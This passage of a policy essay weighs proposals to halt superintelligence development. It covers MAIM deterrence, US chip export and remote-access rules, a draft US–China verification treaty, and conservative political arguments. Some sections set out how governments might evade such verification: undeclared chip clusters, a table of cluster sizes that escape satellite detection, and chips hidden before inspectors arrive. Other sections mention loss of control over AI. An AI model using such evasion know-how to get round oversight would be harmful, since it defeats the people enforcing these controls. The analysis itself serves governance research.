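MAIM also faces a political difficulty in Washington, because it requires America's largest AI projects to remain open to Chinese sabotage, just as mutual nuclear deterrence required that Soviet missiles be able to reach American cities. A senator who wants to protect American laboratories from Chinese hackers may not realize that the plan depends on those laboratories being vulnerable.

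### Hausenloy's deal and the threat behind it

*The AI Deal of the Century?*, a July 2025 RealClearWire article by the independent AI safety researcher Jason Hausenloy, offers a version that is easier for Americans to like. Hausenloy addresses Donald Trump as a dealmaker and takes up Mark Beall's distinction between two races. He argues that America should compete hard in ordinary applications, including drug discovery and drone warfare, but make sure that nobody builds superintelligence. He warns that the winner of an uncontrolled race might be "the AI systems themselves".

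He proposes a deal with China, whose incentive to agree would be a common interest. Many senior Chinese academics have warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and a 2024 report from a Central Committee meeting listed AI as a risk alongside biohazards and natural disasters. He also claims that the United States can "unilaterally prevent China or anyone else from building superintelligence". Training a leading system takes a large data centre full of advanced chips, which can be detected by its electricity consumption. America could put location trackers on all AI chips and threaten cyberattacks on any data centre that broke the rules.

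Hausenloy does not show that these measures would be enough. Electricity use reveals the size of a data centre but not what it is doing, and a cyberattack might only delay a determined government, which could repair the damage and defend itself better next time. He also leaves out the possibility that China would retaliate with threats or attacks of its own. In his version, only America makes threats, whereas under MAIM each country can cripple the other's project.

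If he is right, though, and America can stop China alone, the China objection disappears, because a halt would no longer let China pull ahead. But a supporter of the race could reply that America should stop China and build superintelligence itself. In the invented example, that is better for America than a halt unless p is above 9.1%. China would also have little reason to sign a deal with a country that could restrain it without giving anything in return.

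The power to coerce China therefore makes a halt safer for America, but not more attractive than winning. The argument about loss of control is still needed to make people prefer a halt, and some people cannot be persuaded by it. Hausenloy recalls Ted Cruz's remark that he would rather die and become American paperclips than Chinese ones, and advises Trump to ignore him. Cruz was alluding to a thought experiment in which a runaway AI turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

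### Chip controls for a race and for a halt

Denial can work without an attack, because a company cannot train a leading model without enough advanced chips. People who want America to reach superintelligence first support export controls on these chips because the controls hold China back. The same controls can also attract people who want nobody to reach it, since they lengthen the time China would need to catch up if America stopped.

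Racers and supporters of a halt disagree about what should happen to the chips that China does not get. A racer would want them in American data centres. If the goal is a halt, moving chips from a Chinese laboratory to an American one that is closer to superintelligence may make things worse.

Advocates may also disagree about which chips China should have, depending on whether they still hope for an agreement. As Jensen Huang of Nvidia has complained, a ban on sales gives China more reason to build its own chip industry. Chips made in China will not carry an American tracker. Advocates who hope for an agreement might therefore prefer that China keep depending on American chips that Washington could locate, while those who have given up on one would rather China had none.

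American policy has swung between selling advanced chips and refusing to sell them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has intermittently expanded export controls on them since October 2022. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for the chips. In May 2025, under Trump, it announced that it would not enforce the rule.

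Then it made sales to China easier. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), BIS decides case by case whether to license exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips, instead of presuming that it will refuse. The rule requires an outside laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the buyer to screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. The applicant must also list any remote users with headquarters or a parent company in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

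A Chinese company does not need to import a chip if it can rent time on one in Malaysia. Since November 2023, American law has required a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever its premises are. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement was still in force, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The requirement applied to companies that received the chips, but it was less clear whether it applied to those that rented computing power from somebody else.

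A new rule on renting computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

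The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores just under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting chips between sites. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

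The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain American-owned customers. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements in the rule about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged. The public can comment until 19 January.

BIS (2026) announced the rule as a measure on "American Super Intelligence Technology", by which the administration means AI in general. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed work on the rule and wrote its text. The rule's stated purpose is to stop Chinese companies and others from using rented chips to get around existing restrictions.

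The rule does not limit what anyone may build. A Chinese company with 700 rented chips and an American company with a million can both train whatever they like. A halt would require a limit on training that applied to both.

Congress may soon add to the controls. By 3 December its leaders had agreed to put three more export measures into the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support that day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico. The measures were not yet law on 5 December.

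*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also cover remote access and give Congress 30 days to stop licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced earlier in the year, would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.

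Beijing had already denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Some people want chip tracking for reasons other than the race with China. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) complains that the Act is too weak, partly because she expects very powerful AI soon. She says she has no legal training, but her objections to the committee's version are specific. The bill accepts "periodic" inspections as a security mechanism, and a smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips first. It also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require the mechanisms, and Rehman notes that some of the bill's deadlines are longer than her AI timelines.

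Smuggling is the clearest limit on denial. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China. He maintained that his company had obeyed the law. Leaky controls can still slow a rival down, which is enough for someone who wants to stay ahead, but someone who needs to be sure that no secret project exists would also need inspections inside China.

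### Does security language feed the race?

Some critics of the security argument worry more about what happens once officials see superintelligence as a threat than about whether threatening a rival would work. Political scientists call this process securitisation. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes how someone with authority declares that a thing people value, such as the nation, faces a threat to its existence. If the audience accepts this, it will tolerate measures it would normally reject, such as secrecy, emergency spending or the use of force.

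The threat may be real, but advocates of a halt who convince an audience of the danger can't control which emergency measures it chooses. Governments have often responded to a dangerous foreign technology by building a better one in secret, and almost never by giving the technology up.

In its November 2024 annual report, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended funding a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It defined artificial general intelligence as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which most researchers would call superintelligence.

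This is a clear case of threat language leading towards a state programme, but it is weak evidence that warnings about loss of control backfire. The commission was warning about China, not runaway AI, and its call for a crash programme was deliberate.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) is more awkward for advocates of a halt, because much of its advice is about securing an American project. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who wrote it, run Gladstone AI, a company that advises the government on AI risks. In a 2024 report commissioned by the State Department, Gladstone had warned of a possible extinction-level threat and proposed making it illegal to train models with more than a set amount of computing power. A year later, the brothers examined what a government-backed superintelligence project would need. They described how China could steal from or sabotage American laboratories,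 and still worried that developers might lose control of their systems.

The language of security may not have caused this one company's change of emphasis. The Harrises may simply have concluded that a legal limit had no chance under the new administration. Still, their two reports show how easily the same fears can support a cap on AI one year and plans for a national project the next. China's spies and an uncontrollable system are both reasons for guards, secrecy and government supervision, but a project to build superintelligence can have all three.

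Defenders of the security argument reply that officials act only on threats. Several departments have the budgets and legal powers to respond to a threat to the United States, but none is charged with acting on an appeal to the good of humanity. The history of the chip controls supports this, since the Treasury and the National Security Council probably would not have written a rule about rented computing power in Malaysia to promote international goodwill.

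But those controls apply to the party officials named as the threat. Washington would restrict American companies only if it thought the technology was dangerous in American hands too, and that case is harder to make in committee.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is the best counterexample to the critics. Hendrycks and colleagues use the language of threat throughout to argue against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They think such a project would typically end in extreme escalation, and that the worst foreseeable outcome is everyone's death. In one of their scenarios, America outpaces China and keeps control of an intelligence recursion, but alarms China without getting a superintelligence or a superweapon in return.

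This argument gives American officials who care only about American security a reason for restraint at home, which few arguments about China do. To be persuaded, they have to accept that Beijing can and would sabotage an American project and that the right response is not to build it, but many would ask for better defences first.

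## Verification in place of trust

An agreement that put American inspectors inside Chinese data centres would give Washington information that satellites and spies cannot. Advocates of a halt argue that such an agreement would not require trust, because governments ask for inspections when they expect the other side to cheat. In their draft agreement of November 2025, Scher and colleagues say that verification is central to the agreement because the parties do not trust each other.

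Inspections can deter a government from cheating, and they can give its rival time to respond if it cheats anyway. The invented payoffs used earlier show when deterrence would work. Suppose that p, the chance of losing control, is 7%. Building superintelligence alone while the other country keeps the halt is then worth +23, and a race is worth −22. If detection turns the halt back into a race, and d is the chance of detection, cheating is worth

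23(1 − d) − 22d = 23 − 45d,

which falls below zero once d exceeds about 51%. Inspectors would not have to be infallible. Without some further penalty, though, they could not deter a government that put p at 2%, since it would prefer a race to the halt anyway.

Supporters of the race may need verification too. A former researcher on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team argues in *Contain and Verify: The Endgame of US–China AI Competition* that the contest would not end just because America built powerful AI first, even if it did so safely. America would still have to stop China from building a dangerous system some months later, and would need a way to check that China was not building one.

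### What the draft agreement would require

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and pass everything it learned to both governments.

The central rule would bar anyone from using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a new model, or more than 10²³ to modify an existing one. Leading developers were already exceeding the first limit in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

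Developers could do training runs of up to 10²² operations without permission. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to hand over their training code, allow supervised access to their data, use only approved techniques and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The inspectors could not take data away, but they could remember what they read, so each country would learn how the other's developers train medium-sized models. This check would miss any run on undeclared computers.

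The draft therefore regulates the chips themselves. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and place it in a declared facility. Each country would also list the location, type and number of the chips, update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

America would get an inventory of China's computing power, which it now has to estimate. The inventory should include smuggled chips, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. China would get a much longer list, because America has far more chips, and Chinese generals could use it to choose targets. Either list would omit any cluster that a government decided not to declare.

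New chips are easier to track than old ones. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. America would learn how many AI chips Chinese factories produce, and China would learn how many AI chips American companies buy and where they install them. Untracked chips would most likely come from China's own chip industry, which is still small but depends less on foreign companies that would report a missing shipment.

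Once the chips are in a declared building, inspectors have to know what the chips are being used for. Scher and colleagues propose resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of electricity use and network traffic. Inspectors could also repeat some of the declared work on other chips and check that the results match. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

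Each government would learn roughly what the other's data centres were used for and how busy they were. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Neither government would likely sign without that exception, but a military site is also the natural place to hide a forbidden project.

Without the halt's ban on research, the limits on computation would soon stop working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 41. The ban would also cover work on better AI chips.

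To verify a halt, American and Chinese officials would interview each other's researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Each country would learn what the other's best AI scientists were working on. The leading companies together employ about 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough for an intelligence agency to follow. But a handful of people testing a new idea on ordinary computers could easily go unnoticed.

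Violations would bring sanctions first. If those failed, or there was no time for them, a member with credible evidence could sabotage the offending project, seize its chips or bomb them. Such attacks resemble the threats behind MAIM, but the countries would have agreed in advance on what justified an attack and when it had to stop.

### Gaps that the authors admit

Scher and colleagues believed their scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They admitted that neither government was worried enough to do so, that inspections might leak secrets, and that research on verifying how chips are used was still early. Monitors built into the chips could eventually replace many of the human inspectors, but the researchers expected versions that could resist a hostile government to take another two to five years.

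In his August talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) was blunter about the weak points. He called the check on research "one of our big question marks" and worried that America and China might each set some chips aside before the inspectors arrived and assign a few top scientists to a secret project.

He also worried about delay, because tracking researchers works only while people do the research. Once AI systems do most of it, inspectors would have to check what existing models were being used for in every large data centre, which is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they did not think existing models were obviously capable enough for this to matter. By June 2026 Anthropic was warning that AI systems might be close to building their own successors, so a government adopting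 the draft now could not rely on that judgement.

### How small a secret project could be

Later work has examined undeclared chips more closely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements, including the draft by Scher and colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control declared chips, by cutting their power if necessary, and track new chips through the few companies that make them. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

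The difficulty depends on the cluster's size. The times below come from figures in the draft agreement, extended to a run 100 times over the limit. The descriptions follow Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | 32 years | Almost nothing; it fits in a 12-metre container |
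| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 3.2 years | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.2 days | 117 days | Large cooling plant on a fairly small building |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 2.8 hours | 12 days | A very large site that is hard to conceal |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites with at least 10,000 chips if the owners made no effort to hide them. That conclusion rests largely on one study, in which a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and none below that size. They could not rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government tried to hide one. They estimate that even a thorough search of ownership records would leave around a million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips unaccounted for. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, since the estimates use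 only public information.

A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could pass the limit in little more than a day and reach 100 times the limit in under four months. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to build a superintelligence, so the draft's inspections weaken the objection that China could cheat in secret but don't fully answer it. Even 100,000 hidden chips would be less than a tenth of the roughly 1.1 million that China has according to the same data, and a secret project could not openly buy more. If China cheated, it would probably move much more slowly than it would in an open race.

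Physical inspection is the most developed verification method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. An agreement between rivals would need the most demanding kind of audit, designed to catch an operator who is actively lying, but the same review quotes researchers who consider such audits "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that publishing better methods could also guide evaders.

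### "Trust, but verify"

Ronald Reagan used the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" so often with Mikhail Gorbachev that Gorbachev teased him about it when they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. Andrea Miotti uses the proverb in his call for a ban on superintelligence, and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has also made a verification argument. The phrase is useful because it reminds Republicans that one of their heroes signed an arms treaty with a communist government while openly doubting its word.

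The treaty also brought Soviet inspectors to America. According to Uppsala University (2026), thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. If someone objects that Americans would never tolerate a rival's inspectors on their soil, an advocate can answer that they accepted them under Reagan.

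The precedent is much weaker evidence that an AI agreement would work. Inspectors at Votkinsk could weigh vehicles and x-ray some of them, but they could not enter the factory. They did not need to, because a banned missile is a large object that has to leave by the gate. A trained model is a file, so inspectors would have to go inside or install monitoring equipment.

Governments also owned the nuclear weapons, whereas most of the chips belong to companies that make money from them. Scher points out these differences himself, and uses the old treaties only to argue that inspecting a rival is not a crazy idea. Detecting a violation also does not end it. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when America withdrew, accusing Russia of breaking it.

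### Chinese inspectors in American data centres

An advocate who answers the China objection by promising to inspect China has to admit that China would inspect America too. More reliable checks would give Chinese officials closer access to American companies. Under the draft, an American laboratory would need a Chinese inspector's signature for a planned medium-sized training run. Chinese officials would also interview American scientists, possibly with an American official in the room.

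The United States would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate Chinese cyberattack or airstrike on an American project that broke the rules as a provocation. It could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to give up its large AI clusters or permanently disable them.

An opponent could describe all of this accurately and still call it a surrender of sovereignty. The charge would also fit the views of a president who has attacked global control of AI and who, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), does not want to cooperate with Beijing on the subject.

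Defenders can reply that a country exercises its sovereignty when it signs a treaty, and that America has accepted intrusive inspections before. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and in 1998 Congress passed a law requiring American companies to comply. This is a fair legal answer, but few Americans think their future prosperity depends on chemical weapons, and the convention does not require China's approval before an American factory can start work.

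Scher and colleagues try to protect both the United States and China by giving each a veto. Under their draft, both countries must agree to a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, would have created an international agency whose 15-member council could order these inspections by majority vote, so other countries could have outvoted the United States.

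That change makes the agreement easier to defend in Congress but less effective, because China could refuse the inspection that America most wanted. A refusal would be suspicious, and America could still act on any other evidence it had, but it would then be relying on its own spies and threats, as it would without an agreement.

### Ways to keep foreign inspectors out

Each government could inspect its own companies, share the results, and use satellites and spies to check the other's reports. Americans are used to domestic inspectors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear plant. This kind of reciprocal national monitoring would give no Chinese official the right to enter an American building. It would still be fairly good at finding large data centres, but the United States would rely mainly on Beijing for information about what went on inside Chinese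 ones. That would make verification much less reliable, because the secret project Americans fear most is one run by Beijing itself.

Instruments could replace some inspectors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. If the other side later had doubts, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic. The method does not require a chip that both governments trust, which is an advantage when the governments are rivals.

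But the fingerprints are only raw evidence, and somebody must still check that the declared work was allowed and done correctly. Somebody would also have to install the equipment and make sure nobody had tampered with it or laid another cable. The equipment cannot find a data centre that a government has not declared.

Remote methods can also be more intrusive than an inspector's visit. Scher and colleagues mention, but leave out of their draft, the option of installing kill switches that would let America and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. This would remove much of the need for trust, but it would put Chinese-controlled switches in American data centres.

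Washington would accept a verification body most readily if the United States led it. The body could start with the chips that America exports, whose buyers already have to accept American conditions. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests video inspections of foreign data centres and audits of how much computing power cloud companies provide to their customers. These methods would detect violations but would not enforce anything by themselves, and the paper suggests they could be a trial for wider AI agreements.

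An American-led body would leave out most of China. Beijing has little reason to let Americans inspect its data centres if it cannot inspect American ones, and export conditions do not apply to chips that China makes itself. Such a body might work well in Malaysia or Brazil, but it could not show whether China was complying with a halt.

The remaining option is to do without a verified agreement. A July analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible now, and that each country should take its own safety measures in parallel because they serve its own security. Neither country would have to admit foreign inspectors. But both would keep advancing the technology, so this would be an alternative to a halt rather than a way to enforce one.

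The two governments have so far stayed closer to Carnegie's approach than to the draft. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Scher and colleagues would also begin with joint declarations and secure communication channels. In their plan, both countries would start telling each other where their data centres are before they negotiate training limits or try out the inspections.

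## Appeals to conservatives through sovereignty, human control and deal-making

American conservatives tend to guard national sovereignty closely, so it would be hard to defend Chinese inspectors in American data centres to most of them. Some advocates try to turn that concern into a reason for stopping superintelligence, arguing that several others might also take decisions away from the American people.

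### Four threats to sovereignty

One possible threat to sovereignty is AI itself. The loss-of-control argument applies here too, with self-government at risk as well as survival, and it directly supports a halt.

One appeal to conservatives is the complaint that a few unelected technology executives are deciding how Americans will work, learn and raise their children. This complaint helps the case for a halt because it makes limits on American companies look patriotic, whereas framing AI as a race makes those limits look like they help China. But a law that broke up the companies, or made them pay for the harm they cause, might satisfy the same people without a halt.

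China is the threat Washington knows best, and it is usually an argument against a halt. People who fear Chinese power above all want America to stay ahead, and would accept a halt only with proof that Beijing was complying.

A halt that binds China is also harder to sell to conservatives because it would probably give foreign officials in international bodies some say over American companies. The Trump administration has kept such bodies at a distance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a multilateral dialogue on AI in which the United States took part only at working level. Its representative, a White House science adviser, talked about adoption and economic growth, although most of the non-governmental groups that submitted views beforehand ranked safety first.

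Most advocates who write for conservatives avoid part of this problem by asking for a deal between two presidents instead of a new international agency.

### Miller's "digital borders"

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, relied almost entirely on the first two threats. In September 2025 he spoke at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, for which about 1,200 people had registered, including many administration staff. He later posted the text online as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025).

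Miller said that superintelligence would be ruinous for survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He spent little time on survival because, he said, many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" when he talks about extinction. He instead described what he took to be the industry's best case, in which nobody dies. Superintelligent tutors, he said, would let AI companies decide what children believe. Machines would take every existing job and every new one, leaving families on welfare that the companies paid for. Young people would prefer artificial partners to human ones, and developers with no religion would worship what they had made.

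He also compared superintelligent systems to immigrants. Many in the administration wanted stronger borders, he said, but were neglecting the country's "digital borders" and letting companies grow alien minds in American data centres. He argued that these systems "won't be American in any meaningful sense", would not assimilate, and could copy themselves far faster than any human population grows.

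The comparison helps this audience picture an unfamiliar danger, but it relies on part of what Miller needs to prove. Immigrants clearly have their own aims, whereas experts disagree about whether a trained AI system would have aims that its developers could not correct.

His best-case argument supports a halt more strongly. In the earlier invented example, a superintelligence that America built and controlled was worth +100 to Americans. A listener who accepts Miller's picture would value it much less. If they valued it at +20, building alone would stop being worthwhile at about a 2% chance of losing control, rather than about 9%. A listener who gave it a negative value would prefer a mutual halt even if America were certain to keep control. Miller can therefore persuade people who think the extinction warnings are science fiction. The argument is weaker if China is going to build superintelligence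 anyway, because that listener may still think a Chinese one would be worse.

Miller said that the United States and China are racing off the same cliff, and that Xi Jinping might come to see that the Communist Party would lose its power to an "ASI-emperor". Once leaders understood this, he argued, they could "easily coordinate" on stopping, and nobody would be tempted to cheat. That would be true of leaders who shared his estimate of the danger, since he puts the chance of doom well above 50%. But he had just told the audience that many people are not worried, and he proposed no inspections or chip controls in case a government was not worried either.

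He wanted to halt all development of superintelligence worldwide through strict regulation, treaties and "the will to enforce them aggressively". This is an odd request to make of nationalists, since he also attacked the AI industry as globalist, and a worldwide ban needs more international agreement than the industry does.

Miller also wanted people to ostracise anyone trying to build superintelligence, as traitors to the nation and apostates from the faith. In a comment on the online version, Kaj Sotala objected that Miller claimed to be building a coalition while demonising many of the people who had worked hardest on AI safety. Miller replied that moral stigma was opponents' main social power, and that safety research inside AI companies often served as cover for going faster.

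This tactic has a greater downside than when he spoke, now that so many employees of AI companies have asked for a way to pace development. Camosy (2026), in *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, appeals to religious conservatives in the opposite way. He accepts that transhumanism, the hope of using technology to escape human limits, has followers in Silicon Valley, but he thinks many people at the AI laboratories share the Catholic Church's view of what humans are for.

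### Populists and religious conservatives

Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Trump's first term and now host of the *War Room* podcast, is the best-known populist critic of the AI companies. He told Jon Stokes in an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026) that AI was "the central issue of our time". For Bannon, the question was whether the "tech bros" or the American people would "run the deal". He also objected on religious grounds, saying that developers were "summoning the demon" and doing work that belonged to God, and that nobody could reverse it afterwards.

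Stokes also interviewed Rachel Bovard, a conservative activist who had told the 2025 National Conservatism Conference that transhumanism came "straight from the pathetic boardrooms of hell". But she also told the conference that America should stay ahead of its foreign adversaries in AI, and she welcomes AI as a tool for medicine, transport and data analysis. She distinguishes tools that help people from machines that replace human knowledge, relationships or craft. She did not ask for a halt, but one that left narrow AI alone would fit that distinction quite well.

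Other religious conservatives have objected to parts of the technology that a halt would not affect. Littlejohn wrote in *The right's looming war over AI*, in the evangelical magazine *WORLD*, that Americans must put their children's interests far above those of AI and recognise the threat it poses to them. The chatbots that worry parents already exist, and a ban on superintelligence could leave them all on sale, so parents who want protection from them would need other laws as well.

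Compact's *Conservatives Must Resist AI Accelerationism* makes a religious objection to superintelligence itself. It quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who said in 2023 that people should not fear or resist being succeeded by AI, and should prepare for it. The essay treats this view as a secular version of religious beliefs about the end of the world, one that conservatives should distrust. Someone who agrees has a reason to oppose superintelligence even if engineers learn to control it and Americans build it first.

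Religious thinkers do not always turn such convictions into policy. After Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, CSIS's *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI* credited the Church with connecting the American debate to the question of what it means to be human, which politicians had failed to do. That contribution is still far from a limit on training runs. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, convened a group of mostly socially conservative thinkers to discuss AI and human purpose, but their document deliberately left out the trade-off between speed and safety, according to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'*.

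These critics are also only part of the right. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* identifies three main camps and finds that the sceptics are mostly religious conservatives and populists. The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* argues that the partnership between technologists and traditionalists, which began with Trump's second term, collapsed within a year, with the technology sector's priorities firmly dominant.

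### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute has tried to bring these conservatives together with the left. In January 2026 it invited about 90 people to a secret meeting at a New Orleans hotel, and none of them knew who else was coming. The attendees included church leaders, conservative academics and union officials, according to an account that the Institute for Family Studies republished as *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026).

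The result was the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which Bannon, progressives, unions and faith groups announced on 4 March. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counted 34 principles, grouped under themes such as human control, concentrated power and corporate accountability. In the Future of Life Institute's text, the principles on human control include one headed "No Superintelligence Race". A signatory could care mainly about unions or children and still sign, so the list of supporters is impressive but is weak evidence of how many would put a halt first.

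On 15 September the institute hosted a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Several hundred people attended, and Bernie Sanders and Bannon spoke. Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*, reported that Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi at their summit the following week that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon thought that Congress would take too long to pass a law slowing AI and that the president would have to act alone.

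Bannon and Sanders were furthest apart on China. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Bannon wanted America to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating AI at home. He wanted China to get no chips, legal or smuggled, and no American technology. But his attack on the AI companies matched Sanders's almost exactly. He said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

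So the two men agreed about the companies and disagreed about China, as one would expect from the list of threats to sovereignty. Their policies are not strictly incompatible, since America could cut off China's chips first and use the shortage to get a treaty. But a complete quarantine would be hard to combine with an agreement under which each country's inspectors worked in the other's data centres. While it was being put in place, it would also do nothing to slow American companies, which are the closest to superintelligence.

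### Replies from other conservatives

Many conservatives see all this as helping China. In *'Effective Altruists' Want China To Win The AI Race*, Erwin blames effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much research on AI risk. He compares its members to the hippies who wanted America to destroy its nuclear weapons and hope for the best from the Soviets. He also objects that they put humanity ahead of their own families and neighbours.

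The comparison is fair as a reply to an unconditional American pause. It does not apply to an agreement with inspections, or to Miller, who argued from family and nation and attacks effective altruists himself. The comparison works politically because the idea came largely from people whom Erwin's readers distrust. Nicastro (2026), in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, noticed the White House's allies making the same connection in September. He wrote that they had settled on beating China as their "master rationale" and were testing effective altruism as an enemy at home.

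The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish think tank, argues that Beijing favours arms control for AI because courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. It adds that Beijing knows China is behind in several critical areas.

The point about courts is a strong reason to refuse any treaty that relies on each country to police itself. It is a weaker objection to a treaty with foreign inspectors, although they might still miss a hidden cluster. The point about China being behind partly supports the case for a treaty, because a country that expects to lose a race has a good reason to want it stopped and to keep it stopped, at least until it thinks it could win by cheating.

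Other conservatives object to how much government a halt would need. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require officials to register chips and track researchers. Stokes, who builds AI tools for a living and doubts that superintelligence is possible, thinks the largest laboratories already use warnings about danger to get rules that keep smaller competitors out. He wants AI to spread widely enough that neither a few companies nor a single country controls it. Like Bannon, he opposes the largest laboratories, but a halt would require the central control over computing that he is trying to prevent.

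Miller's talk suggests an answer, though he did not present it as one. He estimated that supporting everyone put out of work by superintelligence would cost the government $20 trillion a year, and he thought the family would end as an economic unit. If he is right, superintelligence would enlarge government far more than a register of chips would. A conservative who expects AI to create new jobs, as earlier technologies did, has no reason to accept the register on those grounds. Pethokoukis (2026) speaks for many of these pro-growth conservatives in *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI*, and rejects any suggestion that conservatives should oppose current or future advances in AI.

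### The appeal to a dealmaker

Some advocates appeal to Trump as a dealmaker. Hausenloy did so in a RealClearWire article in July 2025, and several writers did the same around Trump's two meetings with Xi in 2026.

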